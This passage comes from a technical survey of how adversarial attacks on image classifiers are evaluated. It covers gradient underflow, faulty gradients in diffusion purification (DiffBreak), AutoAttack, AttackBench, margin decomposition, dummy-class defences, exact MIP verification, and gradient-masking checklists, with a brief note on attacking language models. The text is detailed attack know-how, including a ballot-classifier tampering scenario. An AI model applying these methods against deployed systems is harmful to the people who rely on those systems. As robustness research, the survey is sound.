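where $y$ is now the correct label, and $z_{\pi_1}$ and $z_{\pi_3}$ are the largest and third-largest logits. The numerator is the lead of the correct label over its closest rival. The denominator cancels the scale, so multiplying all the logits by 100 leaves the loss unchanged. There are no exponentials to underflow.

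A ballot classifier has only two labels, so there is no third-largest logit. Using the second-largest instead would make the fraction exactly 1 for every correctly classified image, and a constant loss has zero gradient. Mahmood and colleagues therefore dropped the denominator and used $z_{\text{wrong}} - z_{\text{correct}}$. Its derivatives with respect to the correct and wrong logits are −1 and 1, regardless of the gap between them. Without the denominator, the loss again depends on the scale of the logits, but this doesn't affect an attack that uses only the sign of the gradient.

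They compared this loss with cross-entropy using Auto-PGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size. Each cell gives robust accuracy under cross-entropy, then under the logit loss.

| Classifier and training images | Limit 8/255 | Limit 64/255 | Limit 255/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20, clear cases | 100% → 100% | 100% → 50% | 100% → 0% |
| ResNet-20, with borderline marks | 30.4% → 0% | 64.5% → 0% | 64.4% → 0% |
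| SimpleCNN, clear cases | 100% → 100% | 100% → 58.4% | 50% → 0% |
| SimpleCNN, with borderline marks | 82.5% → 82.4% | 49.8% → 0% | 50% → 0% |
| VGG-16 (a deeper network), with borderline marks | 100% → 100% | 0% → 0% | 45.3% → 0% |

At a limit of 255/255, the attacker can replace the whole image, so any accuracy above zero means that the attack failed. A larger limit can only make the attacker's task easier, so it is also a warning sign that the accuracy of ResNet-20 with borderline marks under cross-entropy rose from 16.8% at 4/255 to 64.7% at 16/255.

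The number of zero gradients is a poor guide to the error in robust accuracy, because a zero gradient leaves the attack with no direction to follow whether or not an adversarial example exists. ResNet-20 trained on clear cases had a zero gradient for all 1,000 images, yet at 8/255 the attack using the logit loss found no adversarial examples either. The version trained with borderline marks had zero gradients for only 179 images, but the cross-entropy attack overstated its robust accuracy by 30 points.

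A ballot-reading machine with 90% robust accuracy could still report the wrong winner. Mahmood and colleagues consider a two-candidate race in which one candidate leads by two points and 12% of voters leave the race blank. If an attacker tampered with every ballot and 10% of the altered bubbles fooled the machine, the other candidate could win by half a point.

Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks*, argue that underflow and rounding explain much of the weakness of cross-entropy attacks in general. They keep the cross-entropy loss but first divide the logits by the gap between the top two, treating the gap as a constant, and multiply the results by a factor $T$. With $T = 1$, the logits 49.218 and −48.582 become about 0.50 and −0.50, and the wrong label's probability rises to 0.27. Unlike DLR, this loss uses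 every logit. They calculate the $T$ that minimises the worst-case relative error, and report stronger attacks than with DLR on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

With ten labels, rescaling could improve the attack even in exact arithmetic, because it gives the less likely labels more weight and so changes the direction of the gradient, not only its length as with two labels. A stronger attack therefore doesn't prove that arithmetic was the problem. To separate the two effects, one could run the original cross-entropy attack at much higher precision and see how much rescaling still improves on it.

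This failure also made an early defence look effective. Defensive distillation, from around 2015, trains a network with its logits divided by a constant called the temperature, then removes the division afterwards. With a temperature of 100, a gap of 2 between the divided logits during training becomes 200 once the division is removed, and the cross-entropy gradient underflows. Carlini and Wagner broke the defence with an attack on the logits.

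Compiler-level autodiff would not have helped with the ballot classifiers, because Enzyme would differentiate the same exponentials in the same 32-bit format. Enzyme might return a nonzero gradient on a processor that keeps subnormal numbers, but so might PyTorch. If both tools ran with subnormal numbers flushed to zero, both would return a zero gradient.

### Differentiating a long purification

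Diffusion-based purification adds random noise to an image to drown out the attacker's changes, then removes the noise in many small steps before classification. DiffPure, a well-known version, takes 100 steps on CIFAR-10. GDMP purifies each image four times, with 36 steps each time. At every step, it also pulls the result towards the image it received, which is called *guidance*.

Each purification step runs a large neural network, and saving the intermediate values from all the steps takes more memory than a GPU has, so early evaluations approximated the gradient. The DiffPure paper used the *adjoint method*, which solves a second differential equation to estimate the gradient. Other researchers used BPDA or built the attack on a *surrogate*, a purifier that takes perhaps 10 large steps instead of 100 small ones.

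*Checkpointing* can give the exact gradient with much less memory. The forward run saves only the image after each step. The backward pass then goes from the last step to the first. It reruns each step from the saved input image, differentiates it and discards the intermediate values. This takes about one extra forward run. The gradient is exact only if each step repeats the same computation when rerun.

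*DiffBreak* (Kassis, Hengartner and Yu, NeurIPS 2025) found that earlier checkpointing code often broke this condition or left out part of the gradient. The paper measured how far the resulting gradients were from the correct ones, relative to the length of the correct gradient.

| Fault | What goes wrong | Relative error |
|---|---|---|
| Time values | The solver and the checkpointing code round the time differently, so the second run uses slightly different times | Over 90% from 30 steps onwards, and 100% at 100 steps |
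| Missing guidance | The code ignores how the original image affects the result through the guidance | Over $10^4$ for GDMP |
| Mismatched steps | The code saves images from small steps but differentiates larger ones | About 100% |
| Different GPU routines | The GPU library chooses another convolution routine for the second run | 0.007% |

The first three errors come from a single CIFAR-10 image, so their sizes may not be typical. The paper also takes the 100% error to mean that the wrong gradient is nearly perpendicular to the correct one. That doesn't follow, since a zero gradient would have the same error, as would a gradient of the correct length pointing 60 degrees away from the correct direction.

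The guidance fault is easiest to see in a single simplified step. Let $x$ be the original image, reduced to one number, and let $u = ax$ be the partly purified image. The guidance moves $u$ a fraction $s$ of the way back to $x$:

$$u' = u - s(u - x), \qquad \frac{du'}{dx} = a(1 - s) + s.$$

If the software treats the guidance as a constant, it computes a slope of $a$. With $a = 0.9$ and $s = 0.2$, the computed slope is 0.9 and the true slope is 0.92. But MimicDiffusion, another purification defence, starts from pure noise and uses the original image only as guidance, so $a = 0$. The computed slope is then 0, while the true slope is 0.2. This mistake is easy to make in PyTorch because the guidance is itself a gradient, and by default PyTorch does not record the operations that compute a gradient.

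Kassis and colleagues found the mismatched steps by reading the code of DiffHammer, an earlier attack on purification. Their evidence on time values is weaker, since they say only that several earlier evaluations "likely" used the solver library in question.

They tested their own gradient code, DiffGrad, by comparing the image from every repeated step with the saved one, and found exact matches. This rules out mismatched times and steps, but not missing paths through the guidance. They rely on a derivation to show that the code includes every path. A finite-difference check with the random noise held fixed would test for both kinds of error.

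### How much was the gradient and how much was the protocol

A defence that uses randomness may classify the same adversarial image correctly on one run and wrongly on the next, so its robust accuracy depends on how many runs the evaluator counts. Many earlier evaluations purified the final image once. Liu and colleagues, who also used checkpointing, reported a second robust accuracy that counts an attack as successful if any of 20 purifications leads to a wrong label. Kassis and colleagues used DiffGrad to repeat both tests on DiffPure, on CIFAR-10 with a perturbation limit of 8/255.

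| Gradient code | One purification | Any of 20 purifications |
|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | 62.1% | 56.3% |
| DiffGrad | 48.1% | 30.9% |

Together, the two changes reduced accuracy by 31 points. If the gradient code is changed first, it accounts for 14 of these points and the protocol for 17. If the protocol is changed first, it accounts for 6 and the gradient code for 25. The effects reinforce each other because a better attack makes each purification more likely to fail, and the stricter protocol counts a failure if any of 20 purifications fails.

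The share of the difference due to the gradient is approximate, because the attacks also differed in their number of steps and in how many random runs they averaged for each gradient (EOT). For the single-purification test, Kassis and colleagues averaged 128 runs, compared with 10 to 20 in most earlier work. They used only 256 test images, so each accuracy has a standard error of about three percentage points.

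Attacks did not always need an exact gradient. In the single-purification test on DiffPure, the surrogate, a consistent approximation, reduced accuracy to 48.3%, practically the same as the 48.1% with DiffGrad. The adjoint method, whose supposedly exact gradients had faults, left accuracy at 70.6%.

GDMP kept 75.6% accuracy under BPDA, 24.5% under the surrogate and 19.5% under DiffGrad. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) finds that diffusion purifiers change even clean images too much for BPDA's usual approximation, a slope of 1, to work well.

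Kassis and colleagues also use a harsher protocol, in which the attack runs for up to 100 steps and succeeds if any of 10 purifications at any step gives a wrong label. DiffPure with a larger classifier kept 17.2% accuracy under this protocol. But the protocol allows up to 1,000 purifications per image, and a defence that misclassified an unaltered image just 1% of the time would almost certainly do so at least once in 1,000 runs. Kassis and colleagues measured accuracy on unaltered images from a single purification, so we can't tell from their results how much of the drop in accuracy comes from such chance errors.

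They recommend that defenders purify each image several times and take a majority vote. The same defence kept 39.5% with 10 votes and 47.7% with 128, even though the attack on the 128-vote version used better gradient estimates. GDMP kept 16.8% and 32.8%. Purification therefore seems to provide some robustness at this limit when the gradients are correct. A different attack, which makes smooth changes over larger areas, reduced both defences to about 3% or less under majority voting. But it limits a measure of perceived similarity instead of the change to each pixel, so its results aren't comparable with the others.

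Correcting the gradient mattered most for MimicDiffusion. The original paper reported 92.7% robust accuracy, but Kassis and colleagues measured 25.8% with a majority vote of 128. The voting is unlikely to explain the drop, because it normally helps the defence. When they counted an attack as successful if the defence failed even once, accuracy was 2.7%.

### Whether a compiler would have caught these faults

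Compiler-level autodiff could have prevented some of the errors in purification gradients. Enzyme generates the backward code from the program itself, so nobody would have to write separate code that repeats each step with the same times, step sizes and guidance. Enzyme would also have to differentiate the gradient inside the guidance. A second gradient computed this way would have differed from the faulty ones.

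Enzyme can't differentiate these PyTorch programs directly, and it would also have to choose between storing values and recomputing them. An easier test is to shorten the purification to about ten steps, which fit in memory, and compare the checkpointed gradient with PyTorch's ordinary one. This should reveal mismatched steps and a missing direct path from the original image. It might miss the error in the time values, which grows with the number of steps. It would also miss any guidance that PyTorch treats as constant in both versions, unless the evaluator turned on recording for the guidance gradient.

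### How defenders have responded

The teams behind DiffPure, GDMP and MimicDiffusion do not appear to have published a reply. In *TARO*, a later paper on purification, Wesego and Rooshenas (2026) partly accept the criticism, agreeing that earlier evaluations overstated robustness. They propose a purifier that repeatedly moves the image towards a target computed by a diffusion model, and they include the DiffBreak attack among their tests. In these tests, which they ran themselves, they report better robustness than earlier purifiers under $\ell_\infty$ attacks, but $\ell_2$ attacks were harder to resist.

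Their method shows how a harmless shortcut in a defence can spoil the attack's gradient. In simplified form, each step of the purifier is

$$u' = u + \eta\,(T(u) - u),$$

where $T(u)$ is the target and $\eta$ is the step size. The purifier treats the target as a constant while it calculates this step, which saves computation. An attacker must not do the same, because the target changes with the image. The correct slope is $1 - \eta + \eta\,T'(u)$, but with a constant target it is only $1 - \eta$, as if the purifier merely shrank the attacker's change. Wesego and Rooshenas found that leaving out such terms can severely inflate robustness, so they keep them when they attack the full purifier.

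Other defenders now use checkpointing. *AMRM-Pure* (2026) tests its purifier with full gradients, 200 PGD steps and 20 random runs per gradient. *NADD* (2026), however, still uses the adjoint method where full gradients cannot be computed, though it acknowledges that the method's gradients are inexact.

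## Comparisons of attacks with each other and with exact answers

Correcting the gradient strengthened the attacks on purification defences, but two attacks that use the same correct gradient can still give very different results. Researchers have run many attacks on the same networks to compare them. This shows which attack is strongest, but not how many adversarial examples they all miss. For small networks, a solver can be used to count these misses by proving whether an adversarial example exists for each input.

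### How AutoAttack works

In 2020, a researcher who used PGD had to choose a step size, a loss and a number of steps for each network, and a poor choice could make the network look robust. Croce and Hein designed AutoAttack to remove these choices. It runs four attacks and counts an image as a failure for the network if any of them succeeds:

- Auto-PGD with the cross-entropy loss, for 100 steps.
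- Auto-PGD with the difference-of-logits-ratio (DLR) loss, aimed at nine wrong labels in turn, for 100 steps each.
- FAB, which follows gradients to find the smallest change that alters the label. It also targets nine labels.
- Square, which tries random changes and keeps the ones that help. It runs the network up to 5,000 times and uses no gradients.

Auto-PGD starts with a step size of $2\epsilon$, which is enough to cross the whole allowed region. Each move combines three quarters of a new gradient step with a quarter of the previous move. In a run of 100 steps, the attack decides whether to halve the step size at eight checkpoints (steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99). It does so if fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss, or if the best loss has not improved since the last checkpoint and the step size was not halved there. After halving, it returns to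 the best point so far. The attack therefore explores the region early in the run and refines its best result later.

Croce and Hein compared Auto-PGD with ordinary PGD on 43 networks. With cross-entropy, the best version of PGD left an average robust accuracy of 54.84%, and Auto-PGD left 54.00%. Switching PGD to the DLR loss lowered its average to 50.47%, a drop about five times as large as the one from the automatic step size. Auto-PGD with the DLR loss left 48.53%.

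The four attacks fail on different networks, as these examples show. The figures are robust accuracies.

| Network | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Auto-PGD, DLR | FAB | Square | All four | Originally reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network | 44.75% | 44.28% | 44.75% | 53.10% | 44.04% | 47.04% |
| A CIFAR-10 network with very large logits | 79.67% | 41.16% | 40.73% | 47.99% | 40.22% | 43.17% |
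| k-Winners Take All, CIFAR-10 | 39.99% | 32.34% | 79.28% | 20.44% | 18.50% | 52.4% |
| An MNIST network trained for provable robustness | 95.32% | 94.88% | 96.84% | 93.97% | 93.96% | 96.38% |

The cross-entropy attack failed on the second network because almost every derivative was zero, and dividing the logits by a constant was enough to make it work. On k-Winners Take All, whose loss has many jumps, FAB did not fool the network on any image, and Square did best. The targeted DLR attack was the most reliable. It was always less than 12 points behind the best of the four attacks, while each of the others was at least 59 points behind on at least one network.

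AutoAttack measured a lower robust accuracy than the original papers reported for 48 of 49 networks without randomness. The difference was more than 10 percentage points for 13 of them and more than 30 for eight. The robust accuracy of one MNIST defence fell from 64.25% to 0%. For the one exception, AutoAttack came within 0.03 points of the reported result, which came from PGD with 180 restarts of 200 steps.

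### AutoAttack on randomised defences

Croce and Hein used a modified version of AutoAttack for randomized defences. Auto-PGD averages 20 gradients per step, and Square accepts a change only if it helps on average over 20 runs. They left out FAB because it stops almost exactly on the boundary between two labels, where a little randomness can restore the correct label. This version lowered the reported accuracy in all nine tests, by more than 10 points in seven of them.

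An average of 20 gradients can still be too noisy. In the earlier example, where a derivative averaged 0.1 with a standard deviation of 1, the average of 20 draws has the right sign only 67% of the time. In later work, Boytsov and colleagues' random ensemble and the defense in "Ensemble everything everywhere" both kept well over half their accuracy under AutoAttack but lost most of it to adapted attacks. Randomness was not the only cause in either case.

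### AttackBench and the cost of a poor implementation

Papers that introduce an attack usually report that it beats earlier ones, but they test on different networks and allow different amounts of computation. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) ran 102 implementations of 20 attacks under the same conditions on five CIFAR-10 networks and four networks for ImageNet, a dataset of larger photographs. The implementations came from six public libraries and from the attacks' inventors.

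Cinà and colleagues placed each network inside a wrapper that counted every forward and backward pass and stopped the attack after 2,000 passes per image. The wrapper also kept the best adversarial example from the whole run, whereas many libraries return only the last image. Some attacks look for the smallest successful change, and others work within a fixed limit on its size. To compare the two kinds, they ran each fixed-limit attack at several limits and searched for the smallest limit at which it succeeded.

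Their score, called *optimality*, measures how close an attack comes to the best result that any of the implementations found. Plot robust accuracy against the size of the allowed change, and let $A$ be the area under an attack's curve. Let $A^*$ be the area under the curve obtained by taking the smallest successful change for each image from all the attacks. If $\rho$ is the accuracy on unaltered images and $\epsilon_0$ is the limit at which the combined curve reaches zero, the score is

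$$\frac{\rho\,\epsilon_0 - A}{\rho\,\epsilon_0 - A^*}.$$

Suppose a network classifies two images correctly, and the smallest changes that any attack found are 2 and 4 pixel levels. Then $\rho = 1$, $\epsilon_0 = 4$ and $A^* = 3$, the average of 2 and 4. An attack that needs 3 and 6 levels has $A = (3 + 4)/2 = 3.5$, where the 6 counts as 4 because the plot ends there. Its optimality is $(4 - 3.5)/(4 - 3)$, or 50%. The final score is an average over all the networks for a dataset.

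For $\ell_\infty$ limits on CIFAR-10, targeted Auto-PGD scored 97.6% and the ordinary version 97.5%. Nearly all the leading attacks used only the gradient's direction or sign, and none of the attacks that ranked first had a fixed step size.

Different implementations of the same attack could score very differently:

| Attack and test | Better implementation | Worse implementation | Main difference |
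|---|---|---|---|
| Auto-PGD, CIFAR-10, $\ell_1$ limit (sum of all changes) | 90.9% (original code) | 26% (ART library) | ART restarts five times by default, the original once |
| Auto-PGD, ImageNet, $\ell_\infty$ limit | 97% (AdvLib library) | 39.1% (original code) | AdvLib uses the DLR loss by default, the original cross-entropy |
| Auto-PGD, ImageNet, $\ell_2$ limit | 95.9% (AdvLib library) | 36.2% (original code) | The same difference in loss |

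These gaps come from default settings, not wrong gradients. The first gap also depends on the benchmark's rules, because restarts use up passes that the attack needs for trying smaller limits. In an ordinary evaluation at one fixed limit, extra restarts can only help. The differences in loss are more worrying, because an evaluator who ran the original code with its default settings would get a much weaker attack without any warning.

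Cinà and colleagues also measured how often each attack succeeded with no limit on the size of the change, where it should always succeed. One implementation in the Foolbox library succeeded on only 43% of CIFAR-10 images in the $\ell_\infty$ comparison. The coding errors they describe made attacks crash, which is less dangerous for an evaluator than a weak attack that runs normally. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) advises practitioners to audit an implementation before relying on it.

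An optimality of 100% would mean only that an attack matched the best of the 102 implementations. If all of them missed the same adversarial examples, the score would not show it.

### Imbalanced gradients

A loss can mislead an attack even if its gradient is correct, of ordinary size and free of noise. In *Imbalanced Gradients*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2020) studied this for the margin loss, $z_{\text{wrong}} - z_{\text{correct}}$, which Mahmood and colleagues used on ballots. With more than two labels, $z_{\text{wrong}}$ is the highest wrong logit. The gradient of this loss has two parts, one that raises the wrong logit and one that lowers the correct logit. Suppose increasing a pixel lowers the correct logit at a rate of 3 and the wrong logit at a rate of 1. The margin then rises at a rate of $3 - 1 = 2$, so PGD follows the larger part of the gradient and increases the pixel. But the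 correct logit may soon stop falling, while decreasing the pixel would have raised the wrong logit far enough to change the label.

In each restart, Ma and colleagues' *margin decomposition* attack spends 20 steps on one of the margin's two parts, then 80 steps on the full margin. It alternates between the two parts from one restart to the next. They tested it on 17 defences that use adversarial training, on CIFAR-10 with a perturbation limit of 8/255. For six of these defences, it brought robust accuracy more than two percentage points below the best result from four existing attacks that use a single loss and do not target each label. This table shows four of the six, with standard adversarial training for comparison.

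| Defence | PGD | Margin decomposition | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial interpolation | 73.05% | 45.07% | 36.46% |
| Feature scattering | 69.35% | 42.16% | 36.65% |
| Bilateral adversarial training | 61.20% | 39.39% | 36.61% |
| Sensible adversarial training | 60.61% | 39.91% | 34.19% |
| Standard adversarial training | 45.32% | 44.70% | 44.45% |

Standard adversarial training ranks last of these five defences under PGD but first under AutoAttack. A weak attack can therefore reverse a comparison between defences as well as inflate their scores.

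More computation did little to help PGD. Against 100 restarts of 400 steps, adversarial interpolation still kept 70.70% accuracy on a sample of 1,000 images. Estimating the gradient without autodiff didn't solve the problem either, because the estimate would have the same imbalance. SPSA, which estimates slopes from the network's outputs, succeeded on 24.8% of images with its usual loss and on 40.3% with Ma and colleagues' two-stage loss.

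Three of the six defences use label smoothing, which trains the network to spread some probability evenly over the wrong labels. To test whether label smoothing causes the imbalance, Ma and colleagues trained networks with and without it. In an ordinary network, label smoothing raised accuracy under PGD from 0% to 10.86%, but accuracy under margin decomposition was still 0%. With adversarial training, it raised accuracy under PGD from 45.32% to 51.15%, while accuracy under margin decomposition stayed between 44% and 45%. This is good evidence that label smoothing can weaken PGD without making a network more robust.

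AutoAttack avoids most of the problem, probably because it targets several labels separately. Ma and colleagues replaced two of its four attacks with their own. This lowered the measured accuracy of 13 of the 17 defences, but by at most 0.4 points.

### Dummy classes and AutoAttack's standing in 2026

AutoAttack was still the usual benchmark in 2026. Yu, Feng and colleagues (2026) call it the "de facto gold standard" in *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)*, but they also describe a type of defence whose robustness it badly overestimates.

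The defence gives every label a second, dummy version, so a network for ten labels has 20 outputs. Training pushes adversarial examples towards the dummy version of their correct label. After training, the defence counts "dummy cat" as "cat". Suppose a picture of a cat scores 5 for cat, 4 for dummy cat and 2 for dog. An ordinary attack tries to raise any other score above the one for cat, and dummy cat is the easiest to raise. If the attack succeeds this way, the defence still labels the picture "cat".

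A real success requires some other label to beat both versions of the correct one. Yu and colleagues' attack therefore lowers both scores at once and gives more weight to whichever is higher. On CIFAR-10 with a limit of 8/255, it reduced the accuracy of one such defence from 58.61% under AutoAttack to 32.01% in 100 steps, and to 29.52% in 1,000 steps that also targeted each label. Two other versions of the defence fell by 10 and 26 points. (A chart in the same paper gives 56.80% and 26.42% for the first defence where the main results have 58.61% and 29.52%. The gap is about the same.)

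AutoAttack was optimizing the wrong objective here, so the gradients were not at fault. An evaluator could replace each pair of outputs with the larger of the two and run AutoAttack on the ten resulting scores. It is unclear how much of the gap would remain.

### What the path of an attack reveals

An evaluator can record what happens at each step of an attack, not only whether it succeeds. Durgule (2026), in *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, did this for a small network on Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of greyscale pictures of clothing. He trained one version normally and two on adversarial examples, with limits of 0.1 and 0.2. For each version, he then followed 20 steps of PGD from one random start on each of 3,000 correctly classified images.

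| Version | Robust accuracy at limit 0.1 | Robust accuracy at limit 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Normal training | 0% | 0% |
| Trained at limit 0.1 | 72.98% | 8.35% |
| Trained at limit 0.2 | 75.26% | 68.24% |

The loss rose in almost the same way for the two adversarially trained versions, reaching averages of 0.388 and 0.440. Durgule contrasts this with the 60-point gap between their accuracies at a limit of 0.2, and concludes that loss curves are a poor guide to robustness. But he recorded the curves at a limit of 0.1, where the two accuracies are only about two points apart, so one would expect similar curves.

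His measurements of gradient direction are better evidence. He calculated the cosine similarity between gradients at successive steps, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. Early in the attack it averaged 0.758 for the version trained at 0.1 and 0.198 for the other, although both had nearly the same robust accuracy at that limit. A steady gradient direction is therefore not a reliable sign of robustness, at least for this one small architecture.

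Durgule found that the number of steps before the label changed separated the three versions most clearly. This measure is closely related to robust accuracy, since the attack has failed on any image whose label is unchanged after all 20 steps. If misleading gradients caused the attack to fail, both measures would make the model look more robust than it is.

### Exact answers from a solver

For a small enough network, a solver can determine whether any image in the allowed region changes the label. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, wrote the whole network as a set of linear inequalities with some variables that can only be 0 or 1. For a relu with input $x$ and output $y$, where $x$ lies between a negative number $l$ and a positive number $u$, the conditions are

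$$y \geq 0, \quad y \geq x, \quad y \leq u\,a, \quad y \leq x - l(1 - a), \quad a \in \{0, 1\}.$$

If $a = 1$, the second and fourth conditions force $y = x$. If $a = 0$, the first and third force $y = 0$. The inequalities therefore describe the relu exactly, and $a$ indicates whether it is on or off.

The solver then looks for an allowed image on which a wrong label scores higher than the correct one. It either returns such an image or proves that none exists, without using the network's gradients. The search is difficult because $n$ relus that could be on or off have up to $2^n$ combinations of settings. Tjeng and colleagues reduced $n$ by first working out which relus must stay on or off throughout the allowed region. On one MNIST network with a limit of 0.1, the verifier took 3.5 seconds per image on average. It also worked on networks with more than 100,000 relus, but on harder problems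 it did not finish some images within the 20-minute time limit.

For one MNIST network, an exact solver found an adversarial example for 4.38% of the test images and proved that the rest had none, so the network's true robust accuracy was 95.62%. The solver also found more adversarial examples than a strong gradient-based attack for every training method and architecture tested, on both MNIST and CIFAR-10.

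*On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (2018) shows one of these misses in detail. PGD, run for 200 steps from each of ten random starts, failed to change a network's classification of a handwritten 8 within a perturbation limit of 0.1. An exact solver found an image within that limit that the network classified as a 2. In a two-dimensional slice through the allowed region, the adversarial examples occupied only one corner, and the gradient didn't lead there. Random restarts are unlikely to find such a corner. If an adversarial example requires 20 particular pixels to be in the upper half of their ranges, only about one random start in a million meets that condition.

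A proof that covers only some images can also help to measure an attack, because it puts an upper bound on how many adversarial examples the attack could have missed. The MNIST network in the last row of the AutoAttack table came with a proof that its robust accuracy, at a limit of 0.3, is at least 93.32%. AutoAttack measured 93.96%, so the true value lies between the two. Of the 10,000 unaltered test images, the network classifies 9,838 correctly, and between 442 and 506 of those have an adversarial example. The following figures come from comparing each attack's results with that range.

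| Attack | Images on which it succeeded | Share of vulnerable images it missed |
|---|---|---|
| Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | 306 | 31–40% |
| Auto-PGD, DLR | 350 | 21–31% |
| FAB | 154 | 65–70% |
| Square | 441 | 0–13% |
| All four | 442 | 0–13% |

The gradient-based attacks missed a large share of the vulnerable images, but those images were only a small part of the test set, so cross-entropy Auto-PGD overstated robust accuracy by at most two points. These results may not carry over to other networks, because this network was trained to make proofs possible and because Square was the strongest attack on all nine MNIST networks but on few of the others.

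### When the verifier is wrong

A proof usually concerns the network in exact arithmetic, while the computer runs it with rounding. A small made-up example shows how the two can differ. Let $w = 10^9 \cdot \mathrm{relu}(x - 0.5)$, and let the correct label's lead over the wrong one be

$$(w + 1) - w - 0.5.$$

In exact arithmetic the lead is 0.5 for every $x$, so a verifier would correctly prove that the label never changes. In 32-bit arithmetic the lead is also 0.5 at $x = 0.5$, where $w = 0$. But at $x = 0.6$, $w$ is about $10^8$, where neighbouring 32-bit numbers are 8 apart, so adding 1 has no effect and the computed lead is −0.5. The actual program therefore changes its label inside a region that the verifier had certified as safe. PGD would miss this example too, because the two contributions of $w$ to the slope cancel.

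Training is unlikely to produce such extreme weights, but solvers make their own rounding errors and typically accept values very close to 0 or 1 where the problem requires them to be exact. If this produces a false adversarial example, the evaluator can detect it by running the original network on the image. A false proof is harder to detect because there is no image to test. An evaluator can reduce the risk of a false proof by requiring the correct label to win by more than the possible rounding error, or by using a verifier that accounts for rounding at every operation.

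### Language models

Gradient attacks are harder to apply to a language model than to an image classifier, because the model's input is a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and an attacker can't change a token by a tiny amount. The gradient gives only a linear estimate of the effect of replacing one token with another, and this estimate is often poor because the replacement is a large step. Attacks therefore tend to use the gradient to shortlist replacements, then run the model on each one to see which works best. Recent research generally finds these attacks less reliable than gradient attacks on image classifiers. Methods that need only the model's outputs, such as having a second language model repeatedly rewrite the prompt, often succeed where gradient attacks fail. A failed gradient attack is therefore weaker evidence of robustness for a language model than for an image classifier.

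### A standard suite or an attack for each defence

The main argument for a standard attack suite is that it doesn't depend on the evaluator's skill or motivation. The strength of an adaptive attack depends on the effort put into it, and the inventors of a defence have little to gain from breaking it. In Croce and Hein's study, AutoAttack lowered almost every published robust accuracy without any tuning. A standard suite also tests every defence with the same attacks, whereas comparing two defences by their own adaptive attacks may make the one that received more scrutiny look less robust.

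The argument against relying on a suite is that its methods are fixed and public, so a defence can benefit from a gap in them, either by design or because its inventors kept adjusting it until the score went up. Comparing defences by their scores is also misleading if the suite works well on one and badly on another. AutoAttack reduced the robust accuracy of k-Winners Take All from 52.4% to 18.5% without any knowledge of how the defence works, enough to discredit the original claim. But someone relying on AutoAttack alone would still have concluded that the defence was somewhat robust, whereas Tramèr and colleagues' adapted attack reduced its accuracy to almost zero.

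Croce and Hein present AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences, not as the ultimate attack. An evaluator can run it first, since a defence that fails needs no further testing. If the defence survives, the evaluator should look for features that the suite's designers did not anticipate, such as unusual outputs, randomness or steps that block gradients, and build an attack around them. For the dummy-class defence, an evaluator can see from the rule that turns 20 outputs into ten labels that the suite is attacking the wrong scores.

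## How well the checks for masking work

Evaluators cannot always tell in advance which feature of a defence will defeat a standard attack, so researchers have proposed checks for symptoms of gradient masking. These checks use the results of attacks that the evaluator has already run or can run with little compute. Symptoms are a good reason to try another attack, but their absence is much weaker evidence, because every check misses some kinds of masking.

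### Five warning signs

In 2018, Athalye and colleagues listed five results that are common when a defence masks its gradients. Each would be surprising if the gradients were useful.

1. *One-step attacks do better than iterative ones.* An iterative attack can reach any point that FGSM can reach, and can correct its course on the way. If it does worse, it has probably got stuck.
2. *Black-box attacks do better than white-box ones.* A black-box attacker sees only the network's outputs, while a white-box attacker also has its weights and gradients. Extra information shouldn't make an attack weaker.
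3. *Unbounded attacks sometimes fail.* With no limit, the attacker can replace the whole image, so an adversarial example certainly exists.
4. *Random sampling finds adversarial examples that the gradient attack missed.* Random sampling is a very inefficient search in thousands of dimensions, so a useful gradient should beat it easily.
5. *A larger limit doesn't increase success.* The larger region contains the smaller one, so every adversarial example that was available before is still available.

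Only the unbounded attack has a known correct result, which is success on every input. The other four signs compare one attack with another, or with itself at a different limit, so they can show that an attack missed adversarial examples but not how many. On the provably robust MNIST network from the previous section, for example, the black-box attack Square beat every gradient-based attack, but by less than three points.

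Gomes adds a sign that looks like the opposite of the first one: a large fall in accuracy when the evaluator switches from a one-step attack to a stronger one. Such a fall suggests that the gradient at the original image points in a poor direction. However, his undefended ResNet-18 had 43% accuracy under FGSM and 0% under PGD, so a large fall can also occur in an ordinary network.

### A defence that passes the list

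Athalye and colleagues warned that their list might not cover every case of masking, but many later papers treated it as a test that a defence could pass. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) cites eight of these papers and presents a counterexample.

The counterexample is parametric noise injection (PNI), which adds fresh random noise to a network's weights or to the outputs of its layers each time it runs. A value $v$ becomes

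$$\tilde{v} = v + \alpha \eta,$$

where $\eta$ is normally distributed noise, scaled to the spread of the values in that layer, and $\alpha$ is a strength that the network learns during adversarial training. Popovic and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on 100 ImageNet classes and fine-tuned DeiT-S, a transformer, on all 1,000. They attacked each network with 10 steps of PGD and five restarts, then repeated the attack with EOT, averaging 25 gradients per step for ResNet-50 and 5 for DeiT-S. These are the robust accuracies when each layer's weights share one noise strength:

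| Network and limit | No PNI, PGD | PNI, PGD | PNI, PGD with EOT |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, 2/255 | 65.44% | 70.26% | 62.70% |
| ResNet-50, 4/255 | 50.94% | 60.60% | 44.50% |
| DeiT-S, 2/255 | 42.33% | 44.84% | 40.60% |
| DeiT-S, 4/255 | 27.24% | 31.07% | 25.90% |

Networks with PNI appear more robust than networks without noise under plain PGD, but they are less robust under PGD with EOT. The same reversal occurred in all 16 combinations of network, limit and type of noise. The noise may have reduced robustness by also weakening the adversarial examples used in training. The networks with PNI were more accurate on unaltered images, which fits this explanation.

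The evidence that PNI passes the checks on the list is weaker than the evidence that it masks gradients. Popovic and colleagues rely on the original PNI paper for most of the list. They retest only the comparison between one-step and iterative attacks, which PNI passes. At 4/255, the ResNet-50 in the table kept 71.24% accuracy under FGSM and 60.60% under PGD.

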